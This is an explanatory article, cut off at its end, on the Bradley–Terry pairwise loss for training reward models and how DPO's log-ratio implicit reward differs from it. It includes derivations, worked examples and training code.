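# The Bradley–Terry pairwise loss and how DPO's reference-policy objective differs from it

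## Preference pairs, scores and policies

The Bradley–Terry pairwise loss is a training objective for models that learn to rank items from records of which of two someone preferred. It is named after a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. AI developers use the loss to train a model that scores chatbot answers, based on people's choices between them, and then train the chatbot on those scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a shortcut, DPO, which applies the same loss to the same kind of data but trains the chatbot directly, without a separate scoring model. Meta used DPO or a variant of it to train Llama 3 Instruct, as did Nvidia for Nemotron 4 340B and the Allen Institute for AI for Tülu 3, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026).

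### From a human choice to a preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a labeler's choice between them. Lambert gives two possible answers to a user who has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. One briskly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests a single run-through followed by rest. If the labeler prefers the warmer answer, it becomes the chosen response and the brisk one becomes the rejected response.

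"Chosen" means only that the labeler preferred that answer to the other one shown, so both may be wrong or both excellent. The data usually doesn't include how strong the preference was. Lambert notes that some early projects collected this on an eight-point scale, then reduced it to a binary choice before training.

Developers could instead ask labelers to score each answer out of five, but every labeler would have to read the scale the same way, and one person's 4 is easily another's 3. Choosing between two answers needs no scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made an early case for comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human feedback. They found comparisons easier for people to give "in some domains", and equally useful for learning what people wanted. Their finding concerns video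 clips of one or two seconds, which contractors typically judged in three to five seconds, rather than page-long chatbot answers.

Language-model developers mostly train on comparisons, but these can be built from individual ratings. In UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of machine-made preferences, each pair consists of the top-rated answer and a randomly picked lower-rated one. Developers can also have experts write good answers for the model to learn from. Rafailov and colleagues point out that relative judgments are often easier to collect than these demonstrations, which is a reason to choose comparisons over demonstrations but not over ratings.

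### Scores and the sigmoid

A score is the single number that a model assigns to a candidate, which here means a response together with its prompt. When developers use the score to train a chatbot they call it a reward, and they call the network that produces it a reward model. Nobody tells the network what the numbers should be. The data contain only choices, so something has to convert two scores into a prediction about a choice. The sigmoid function does this:

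$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, maps any real number to a number between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at $z = 0$, about 0.88 at $z = 2$, and about 0.12 at $z = -2$. In the Bradley–Terry model, $z$ is the first response's score minus the second's, and $\sigma(z)$ is the probability that a labeler picks the first. If the first response scores 3.5 and the second 2, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability is about 0.82. Scores of 103.5 and 102 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts.

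The pairwise loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice, averaged over all preference pairs. (All logarithms here are natural.) In the example the loss is $-\log 0.82 \approx 0.20$. Had the labeler picked the brisk answer, it would have been $-\log 0.18 \approx 1.70$. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, which means pushing the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones.

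### Policies and log-probabilities

A chatbot's language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the prompt and the response so far, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one, rather than a score. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a special end-of-sequence token. This process gives every complete response a probability, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to the prompt. Researchers call a model in this role a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$.

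To find that probability, multiply the probabilities of the tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. Say the panicking user gets the very short answer "Sleep first", made up of three tokens: "Sleep", "first" and the end-of-sequence token. If the policy gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 in turn, the response has a probability of $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.04$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and this sum is the log-probability of the response:

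$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log 0.2 + \log 0.5 + \log 0.4 \approx -1.61 - 0.69 - 0.92 = -3.22$$

Logarithms are a practical necessity because the probability of a whole response can be too small for a computer to handle easily. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.5, the response has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$ and a log-probability of about −139. Such a low value does not mean the response is bad, because any particular long response is very improbable, even a very good one.

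A reward model and a policy can have nearly the same architecture. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, distinguish networks by their output. A network that predicts tokens outputs a distribution over the vocabulary, while one that encodes a text outputs a representation of it, usually a series of vectors. A typical reward model starts as a language model and keeps its internal layers, but adds a small linear layer that maps the internal state at the response's last token to a single number.

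For a 200-token response, a policy produces 200 distributions over the vocabulary, while a reward model produces one number. The policy can generate text, but the reward model can only score text that comes from somewhere else. A policy's probabilities must also add up to 1 over all possible responses, so making one response more likely takes probability away from others. A reward model's scores have no such constraint, so it can score every response to a prompt at 50 if that fits the data.

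### The three stages of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train a policy. The best-known early version is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 in three stages (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Stage one is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the language model trains on them by next-token prediction, as it did on web text, except that the loss now covers only the answer tokens. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. In Lambert's example, a model trained only on web text may continue "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, while a fine-tuned one answers that it is Paris. Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the answers people wrote but makes no use of bad answers.

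In the second stage, labelers compare answers from the model, and the developers use the pairwise loss to train a reward model to predict the labelers' choices. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into pairs, so a ranking of four answers gives six. The reward model therefore learns the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, not "human values" in any broader sense.

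Stage three needs no human labels. The policy, starting from the fine-tuned model of stage one, writes answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become likelier. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Left to itself, this process would chase the reward model's numbers wherever they led, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure the policy's distance from it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

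$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The sum runs over all possible responses. Suppose a prompt has only two, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy has moved to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is then $0.8 \log 1.6 + 0.2 \log 0.4 \approx 0.19$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is also not symmetric, and swapping the two policies in this example gives 0.22. RLHF puts the policy first, so the responses it is most likely to generate get the most weight. Summing over every response is impossible with real text, so training software estimates the divergence from responses sampled from the policy.

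Rafailov and colleagues write the whole aim of stage three as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_\phi(x, y) \,\big] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

that is, the average reward of the policy's own answers minus $\beta$ times the divergence. A large $\beta$ holds the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it go further in search of reward. They give two reasons for having the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it trained on, and a policy without any restraint may narrow to a handful of high-scoring answers.

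The recipe worked well enough to become standard. OpenAI's labelers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. But the recipe requires training or running several networks, and the policy has to keep generating text during reinforcement learning. DPO keeps the supervised fine-tuning and the preference pairs, and replaces everything after that with a single training run on the pairs.

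### The two losses side by side

The reward model of stage two minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r) \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma \big( r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r) \big) \Big]$$

and DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r) \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma \Big( \beta \big( \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x) \big) - \beta \big( \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x) \big) \Big) \Big]$$

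| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$ | the prompt |
| $y_c$, $y_r$ | the chosen and the rejected response |
| $\mathcal{D}$ | the dataset of preference pairs |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | the average, here over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$ |
| $\sigma$ | the sigmoid function |
| $r_\phi(x, y)$ | the score that the reward model gives to response $y$; $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters |
| $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | the probability of $y$ under the policy in training; $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters |
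| $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ | the probability of $y$ under the reference policy, whose parameters stay fixed |
| $\beta$ | a positive number that the developer sets before training |

The outer function is the same in both: take the score of the chosen response, subtract the score of the rejected one, apply the sigmoid, take minus the logarithm, average. The difference is in the score. To see it, define

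$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \big( \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big)$$

and put $\hat r_\theta$ where the first loss has $r_\phi$. The result is the second loss. The difference in brackets is a log-ratio, the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r_\theta$ the implicit reward. It is positive for a response that the policy now finds likelier than the reference does, and negative for one it finds less likely.

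In the earlier example of the panicking presenter, DPO training might raise the warm answer's log-probability to 10 above its value under the reference policy and lower the brisk answer's to 5 below. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards are then 1.0 and −0.5. Their difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. The reward model's scores of 3.5 and 2 gave the same result because they also differ by 1.5, and the loss depends only on the difference.

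Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss changes $\phi$ and produces a reward model, which must then be used in stage three to improve a chatbot, while minimising the DPO loss changes the chatbot's own parameters, $\theta$. The reward model can assign any scores that fit the choices, whereas DPO can change a response's implicit reward only by changing how probable the chatbot makes that response relative to a fixed reference policy.

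DPO derives the log-ratio it uses as a score by solving the stage-three objective for the reward, which brings $\beta$ into the DPO loss. In RLHF, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy and does not appear in the pairwise loss. DPO has no separate penalty term, and the same $\beta$ multiplies the log-ratio inside the sigmoid.

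## How the Bradley–Terry model gives the pairwise sigmoid loss

### From strengths to scores

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players from tournaments in which some pairs had met more often than others. In a paper that some scholars date to 1928 and others to 1929, he gave each player an unknown positive number, the playing strength $p$, and set the probability that player $i$ beats player $j$ to

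$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A player of strength 3 should therefore beat a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. Bradley and Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952. According to Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, they did not cite Zermelo and may not have known his paper. Glickman also says that Zermelo asserted the formula without arguing for it.

Later authors supplied the arguments, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen of them. One is that Zermelo's formula is the simplest that meets three conditions. The probability must depend only on the two strengths, equal one half when they are equal, and approach 0 or 1 as either strength shrinks to zero or grows without limit. Zermelo's formula is the only one that meets these conditions with two arithmetic operations,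 and no formula meets them with fewer.

Another argument uses odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Under Zermelo's formula the odds of $i$ against $j$ are $p_i / p_j$, so odds multiply along a chain. If A's odds against B are 3 to 1 and B's odds against C are 2 to 1, then A's odds against C must be 6 to 1, even if A and C have never met. In 1955 the statistician I. J. Good derived the formula from this multiplication rule.

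Strengths have to stay positive, which is a nuisance when a computer is adjusting them. Their logarithms can take any value, so define the score of item $i$ as $s_i = \log p_i$, which makes $p_i = e^{s_i}$. Substituting, and then dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_i}$, gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

This is the sigmoid of the score difference. Adding one point to the difference multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.72. Elo ratings in chess use a version of this scale, on which a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by 10. Strengths of 3 and 1 become scores of 1.10 and 0, a gap of about 191 Elo points.

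### Noisy scores as a second route

The same formula comes out of a story about noisy judgment. Suppose that each item has a fixed score, that a judge perceives this score plus some random noise, different each time, and that the judge picks whichever item seems better at that moment. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this account in 1927 with noise from a normal distribution, which leads to a slightly different curve from the sigmoid. To get the sigmoid exactly, draw the noise $\varepsilon$ for each item independently from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right:

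$$P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$$

The perceived score $b_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i$ then has the cumulative distribution $F_i(x) = \exp(-e^{-(x - s_i)}) = \exp(-p_i e^{-x})$, with $p_i = e^{s_i}$ as before. If $b_i$ happens to equal $x$, item $i$ wins with probability $F_j(x)$, the chance that $b_j$ falls below $x$. Averaging over all the values that $b_i$ could take, and substituting $u = e^{-x}$ on the way, gives

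$$P(b_i > b_j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} F_j(x)\, F_i'(x)\, dx = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} p_i e^{-x} \exp\!\big(-(p_i + p_j) e^{-x}\big)\, dx = p_i \int_0^{\infty} e^{-(p_i + p_j) u}\, du = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is the sigmoid. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming only that the perceived difference is logistic, with its centre at the true score difference and a scale of 1. That scale sets the unit of the scores. If the scale were doubled, doubling the score differences would give the same predictions.

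As Hamilton and colleagues retell it, Thompson and Singh offered a reason in 1967 why the noise might be Gumbel. They supposed that a sensation arises from a large number of small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the noise tends towards a normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model. If the strongest stimulus decides the sensation, the noise tends towards a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimulus, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. The formula can be used without knowing whether either account fits a labeler comparing two chatbot answers.

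In practice, the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models usually give very similar fits. If Thurstone's curve is scaled so that both models give the favourite a probability of 0.75 at the same score difference, then at twice that difference Bradley–Terry gives 0.90 and Thurstone 0.91. The models differ proportionally more in the underdog's chances in the tails. At four times the original difference, the underdog wins 1.2 per cent of the time under Bradley–Terry but only 0.35 per cent under Thurstone.

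### From recorded choices to the loss

In practice, the scores are unknown and have to be estimated from the recorded choices. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the scores that make those choices most probable. Zermelo estimated players' strengths this way when the method was still new, and applied it to the New York tournament of 1924.

Take $N$ comparisons, and let $c_k$ be the item chosen in comparison $k$ and $r_k$ the item rejected. If the outcomes are independent given the scores, the probability of the whole record is a product:

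$$\prod_{k=1}^{N} \sigma(s_{c_k} - s_{r_k})$$

The logarithm turns this product into a sum without moving its maximum, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. Changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, and dividing by $N$ turns the sum into an average:

$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma(s_{c_k} - s_{r_k})$$

This is the pairwise loss, here with one free score per item in place of the reward model's $r_\phi(x, y)$.

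*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual analysis assumes not only independence but also that the choice of which items to compare is unrelated to how good they are. UltraFeedback doesn't meet the second assumption, since each of its pairs includes the top-rated answer.

The loss is the one used in logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Each item has a column in a table and each comparison has a row, with 1 in the first item's column, −1 in the second item's column and 0 everywhere else. With three players A, B and C, a game between A and C becomes the row $(1, 0, -1)$. Multiplying each entry by its player's score and adding the results gives $s_A - s_C$, the logarithm of the odds that A wins. The scores are the regression weights, and Glickman notes that standard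 logistic regression software fits them quickly, whereas Zermelo's algorithm converges slowly. Treating the model as a regression also makes it easy to extend. For example, a constant term can represent the advantage of playing white in chess, or a labeler's habit of favouring whichever answer comes first.

Machine learning researchers adopted the loss but replaced the list of scores with an arbitrary scoring function. Burges, Shaked and colleagues at Microsoft used it to train RankNet, a neural network that ranks search results (*Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, 2005). They allowed the target to be any probability $\bar P$ that the first item should rank higher, giving the loss $-\bar P \log \sigma(d) - (1 - \bar P) \log \sigma(-d)$ for a score difference $d$. Setting $\bar P = 1$ recovers the loss above, while $\bar P = 0.5$ represents a tie and puts the minimum at $d = 0$. In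 2017, Christiano and colleagues used the same loss for their reward model, setting $\bar P = 0.5$ when the person judged a pair equally good and discarding pairs the person couldn't compare.

### How hard each pair pulls

For a single pair with score difference $d = s_c - s_r$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(d) = \log(1 + e^{-d})$. Differentiating it gives

$$\frac{d}{dd} \log(1 + e^{-d}) = \frac{-e^{-d}}{1 + e^{-d}} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{d}} = -\sigma(-d)$$

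The derivative of the loss is $-\sigma(-d)$ with respect to the chosen score and $+\sigma(-d)$ with respect to the rejected score, so gradient descent on the scores raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one by the same amount. Since $\sigma(-d) = 1 - \sigma(d)$, the size of each derivative is the probability that the model assigned to the choice the labeler did not make.

| Score difference $d$ | Probability given to the labeler's choice | Loss | Size of gradient |
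|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is about 55 times as large for a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 4 points as for one that it ranks correctly by 4 points. Training therefore focuses mostly on pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right. But the gradient never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the two scores even when they are already well separated.

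The size of the gradient also never exceeds 1. When $d$ is very negative, the loss rises by about 1 for each further decrease of 1 in $d$. Burges and colleagues expected this roughly linear growth to make the loss more robust to wrong labels than a quadratic loss, whose gradient keeps growing with the error.

A wrong label can still harm training, because a pair that the model scores correctly but the labeler marked backwards gets nearly the maximum gradient. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, since human raters make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. The predicted probability becomes $0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$, which never drops below 0.05, so the loss on a single pair never exceeds about 3.0. At $d = -4$, the size of the gradient falls from 0.98 to 0.24.

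### Fitting scores to win counts

Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four. With $d = s_A - s_B$, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\big(3 \log \sigma(d) + \log \sigma(-d)\big)$$

Each of A's three wins contributes a gradient of magnitude $\sigma(-d)$ that raises $d$, and B's one win contributes a gradient of magnitude $\sigma(d)$ that lowers it. These balance when $3\,\sigma(-d) = \sigma(d)$, so $\sigma(d) = 3/4$ and $d = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. At that point, each of A's wins contributes 0.25 and B's win contributes 0.75. The average loss is 0.562, compared with 0.693 at $d = 0$ and 1.018 at $d = 4$, where the model assigns A far too high a probability of winning.

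The fitted model thus predicts that A wins three times in four, as in the data. Similarly, with more players, the best fit makes each player's predicted number of wins, over the games actually played, equal to their actual number. Ranking by score is the same as ranking by wins if everyone has played everyone else equally often, but the two rankings can differ on an uneven schedule because a win over a strong opponent counts for more.

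If A wins all four comparisons, the average loss is $\log(1 + e^{-d})$, which keeps falling as $d$ grows, so no finite difference minimizes it. The loss is 0.313 at $d = 1$, 0.018 at $d = 4$ and 0.00005 at $d = 10$. A could only be certain to win if B's strength were zero, which the model doesn't allow. Burges and colleagues similarly note that no set of strengths reproduces a ranking of three items in which the higher item always wins.

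For larger sets of players, Lester Ford published the exact condition in 1957. Finite best scores exist, and are unique up to a constant added to all of them, if and only if every split of the players into two groups leaves someone in each group who has beaten someone in the other. A single unbeaten player breaks this condition.

The usual remedy is to discourage extreme scores, with either a penalty on their size or a prior. A simple version adds one imaginary win for each side. A's record of four to nil then becomes five to one, and the fitted difference is $\ln 5$, or about 1.61.

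In chatbot preference data, a response often appears in only one pair, so the chosen response has won every comparison it was in. If each response had its own free score, fitting the model would push the gap between the two scores in such a pair toward infinity. A reward model computes all its scores from one shared set of parameters, so fitting one pair can limit the score gap in another.

### What the choices leave undetermined

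Predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. It multiplies every strength by the same factor. To get a unique answer, the statistician has to fix the level by convention. Zermelo made the strengths add up to 1, or to 100 in his chess example, while modern authors usually make the scores add up to zero. Christiano and colleagues likewise normalised their rewards to an average of zero, because the comparisons do not determine the position of the rewards.

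The data do determine how far apart the scores should be, because rescaling the scores changes the predicted probabilities. For example, doubling every score turns a difference of 1.10 into 2.20 and raises the predicted probability from 0.75 to 0.90.

Responses to prompts leave much more freedom than chess results do. Labelers compare two responses to the same prompt, and never a response to one prompt with a response to another. Take any function $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and define a new reward $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)$. Then

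$$r'(x, y_c) - r'(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) + f(x) - r(x, y_r) - f(x) = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

so every predicted probability, and therefore the loss, stays exactly as it was. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such an $f(x)$, and their derivation of DPO relies on this freedom to cancel a term that would be too expensive to compute.

Fang and colleagues use a graph with a point for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. Fixing one constant determines all the scores only if the graph is connected. In preference data, each prompt's responses form a separate part of the graph, so their scores can all shift by an arbitrary constant. Suppose a reward model gives 3.5 to the warm answer for the panicking presenter and 1 to a pasta recipe requested in a different prompt. Under the pairwise loss, these scores are no evidence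 that the first answer is better, because adding 10 to the scores of all responses to the recipe prompt would fit the choices equally well.

### Rankings and cycles

Sometimes a labeler ranks several responses instead of choosing between two. The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to full rankings by filling the places from the top. It picks the first item with probability proportional to its strength, then picks the second in the same way from those that remain, and so on. For a ranking of $K$ items, numbered from best to worst, this gives

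$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{l=k}^{K} e^{s_l}}$$

With strengths of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the ranking A, B, C has probability $\frac{3}{6} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$. With only two items, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Adding Gumbel noise to every score and then sorting produces rankings with these probabilities.

The model rests on an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, which states that the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on what else is on offer. In a well-known counterexample, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under Luce's axiom, the car and the red bus must stay equally likely, so if the two buses are also equally likely, the commuter drives only a third of the time.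 But someone who doesn't care about the colour of buses would still drive half the time. The same problem can arise when two responses in a ranking are nearly identical.

The Bradley–Terry model can't represent cyclic preferences, because it gives each item a single score. Suppose A beats B three times in four, B beats C three times in four, and C beats A three times in four. Each item has won half of its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair. The average loss is then 0.693, while a model that set each pair's probability separately would reach 0.562. More data doesn't close this gap. Fang and colleagues count $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities for $n$ items, but only $n - 1$ free score differences. For ten responses to one prompt, that is 45 probabilities and 9 differences.

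A developer who has full rankings can fit Plackett–Luce to them, or break them into pairs and use the pairwise loss, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The six pairs from a ranking of four responses are not independent, because ranking A above B and B above C implies A above C, but the pairwise loss treats them as separate judgments.

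## Training a scoring model with the pairwise loss

### One training step

To turn a language model, usually one that has gone through supervised fine-tuning, into a reward model, the developer replaces the layer that produces token probabilities with a scalar output layer. This layer is a list of weights $w$, one for each number in the internal state $h$, plus sometimes a constant $b$:

$$r_\phi(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b$$

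A constant added to every score cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the pairwise loss never changes it. Reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). The output layer contains only a tiny fraction of these parameters, and training usually adjusts the whole network.

In each step, the software runs the prompt with the chosen response through the network, then the prompt with the rejected response through the same network, and subtracts:

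```
for prompt, chosen, rejected in preference_pairs:
    s_chosen   = reward_model(prompt + chosen)     # one number
    s_rejected = reward_model(prompt + rejected)   # same weights
    loss = -log_sigmoid(s_chosen - s_rejected)
    loss.backward()                                # compute gradients
    optimizer.step()                               # adjust the weights
    optimizer.zero_grad()                          # clear them for the next pair
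```

Training code typically processes many pairs at once and averages their losses. It computes the logarithm of the sigmoid in a single function, because the sigmoid of a very negative difference would round to zero, which has no finite logarithm. Lambert writes that developers most commonly go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

A toy network whose internal state has two numbers, instead of several thousand, illustrates one training step. The chosen response produces the state $(1, 2)$, the rejected one produces $(2, 1)$, and the weights are $(0.5, 0.1)$. The chosen response scores 0.7 and the rejected one 1.1, which is the wrong order, and the loss is 0.91. By the gradient formula from the previous section, the step moves the weights in the direction of the chosen state minus the rejected one, $(-1, 1)$, scaled by $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60$ and the step size. With a step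 size of 0.5, the new weights are $(0.20, 0.40)$. The chosen response then scores 1.00 and the rejected one 0.80, and the loss falls to 0.60.

Here one score rose by as much as the other fell, but this depends on the states. If the rejected response had produced the state $(1, 1)$, the weights would have moved in the direction $(0, 1)$ and both scores would have risen, the chosen one by twice as much. Because the model computes both scores with the same weights, a small enough step on a pair widens the gap between the scores but doesn't guarantee which way each one moves.

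This training loop uses no reference model. The network starts with a language model's weights, but no term in the loss compares it with that starting point. The network also could not give the probability of a response, because its token layer has been removed.

### Ranking things other than answers

The loss takes two scores and a record of which candidate won, so the candidates can be anything a network can score. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to reasoning traces, the working a language model writes before its final answer. They replaced the output layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which predicts tokens, with one that produces a single score, then trained the model with the plain pairwise loss on 103,000 pairs of traces.

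The researchers collected traces from several open models on maths and science problems and kept only those that reached the correct answer, so the traces in each pair differ only in the quality of their reasoning. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged which trace was better using summaries of each one's structure and main steps. It judged each pair repeatedly and in both orders, and the researchers kept only consistent verdicts that were not ties.

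The finished model agreed with the verdict on 88.6 per cent of about 1,500 held-out pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on 78.6 per cent when it compared the raw traces directly. Most of its shortfall came from declaring ties, and it agreed on 93 per cent of the pairs where it picked a winner. These figures measure agreement with an automated judge, since the held-out labels came from the same procedure as the training labels. The effect on answers is better evidence that the scores are useful. When Qwen3-8B wrote 16 traces for each problem of a 2024 mathematics competition, choosing the highest-scoring trace gave the right answer 64.0 per cent of the time, up from 44.7 per cent with a single trace.

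### The last token and the ranked set

A typical language model reads from left to right, so its internal state at each token reflects only that token and the ones before it. In the answer "Sleep first", the state at "Sleep" cannot reflect "first". Only the state at the final token covers the whole response, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the final token or the end-of-sequence token as the usual place to read the score. When a batch contains responses of 120 and 200 tokens, the software pads the shorter one with 80 meaningless tokens. Reading the score from the last of those would be a mistake, so Lambert's sample code looks up the last real token in each response.

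Some reward models produce more than one number per response. As Lambert explains, an outcome reward model predicts at every token whether the answer will be correct, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Both learn from labels on single responses rather than pairs. But if a developer pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one and applies the pairwise loss, the result is still a Bradley–Terry reward model.

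Ranked sets need different handling from separate pairs because the pairs in a ranked set share responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses yield 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. If the developer shuffles all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass trains on each of those responses eight times, and Lambert reports that the reward model overfits. OpenAI instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. The averaging also keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as one with four, which yields only six pairs. Grouping reduces computation too, because the network scores each of the nine responses once, whereas 36 separate pairs would take 72 forward passes.

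The makers of Starling, an early family of open chatbots trained with RLHF, used the Plackett–Luce loss on the whole ranking instead of splitting it into pairs. Lambert notes that developers use a reward model trained this way like any other.

### Centring the scores

The pairwise loss leaves the level of the scores open, separately for each prompt. This doesn't matter when a developer only wants the best of several responses to one prompt, but it does when the scores from several reward models have to be combined. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studies such combinations, for example taking the lowest score that any of the models gives, so that a policy can't profit from one model's mistake. If one model's scores for a prompt lie around 100 and another's around 0, the lowest score always comes from the second model and the first has no influence. The paper's remedy is to add a small penalty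 on the sum of the two scores in each pair:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big) + \eta \, \big(r_\phi(x, y_c) + r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is a small positive number. The penalty pulls scores of 103.5 and 102 towards 0.75 and −0.75, which have the same difference and so give the same prediction. It depends only on the sum of the scores, so it doesn't stop the gap between them from growing.

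*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a simpler method, subtracting a running average of recent scores. This removes a constant that all prompts share, but not one that differs from prompt to prompt.

The absolute level of the scores also matters if a later step applies a nonlinear function to them. When Zhang and colleagues used their trace scores in reinforcement learning, they gave wrong answers a reward of 0 and right answers a reward of $0.8 + 0.2\,\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the trace's score. Traces with scores of 3.5 and 2 would get rewards of 0.994 and 0.976. If both scores were 100 points higher, both rewards would round to 1, and the better reasoning would get no extra reward.

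Even a centred score does not measure absolute quality. The penalty pulls the average score of a pair towards zero whether both answers are excellent or both are useless. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* criticises Bradley–Terry reward models for this lack of an absolute measure, because it leaves developers without a trustworthy threshold for accepting a response as good enough.

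### Margins for strong preferences

The plain loss treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. When Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, it had labelers' judgments of how strong each preference was, and it put them into the loss as a margin $m$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r) - m(y_c, y_r)\big)$$

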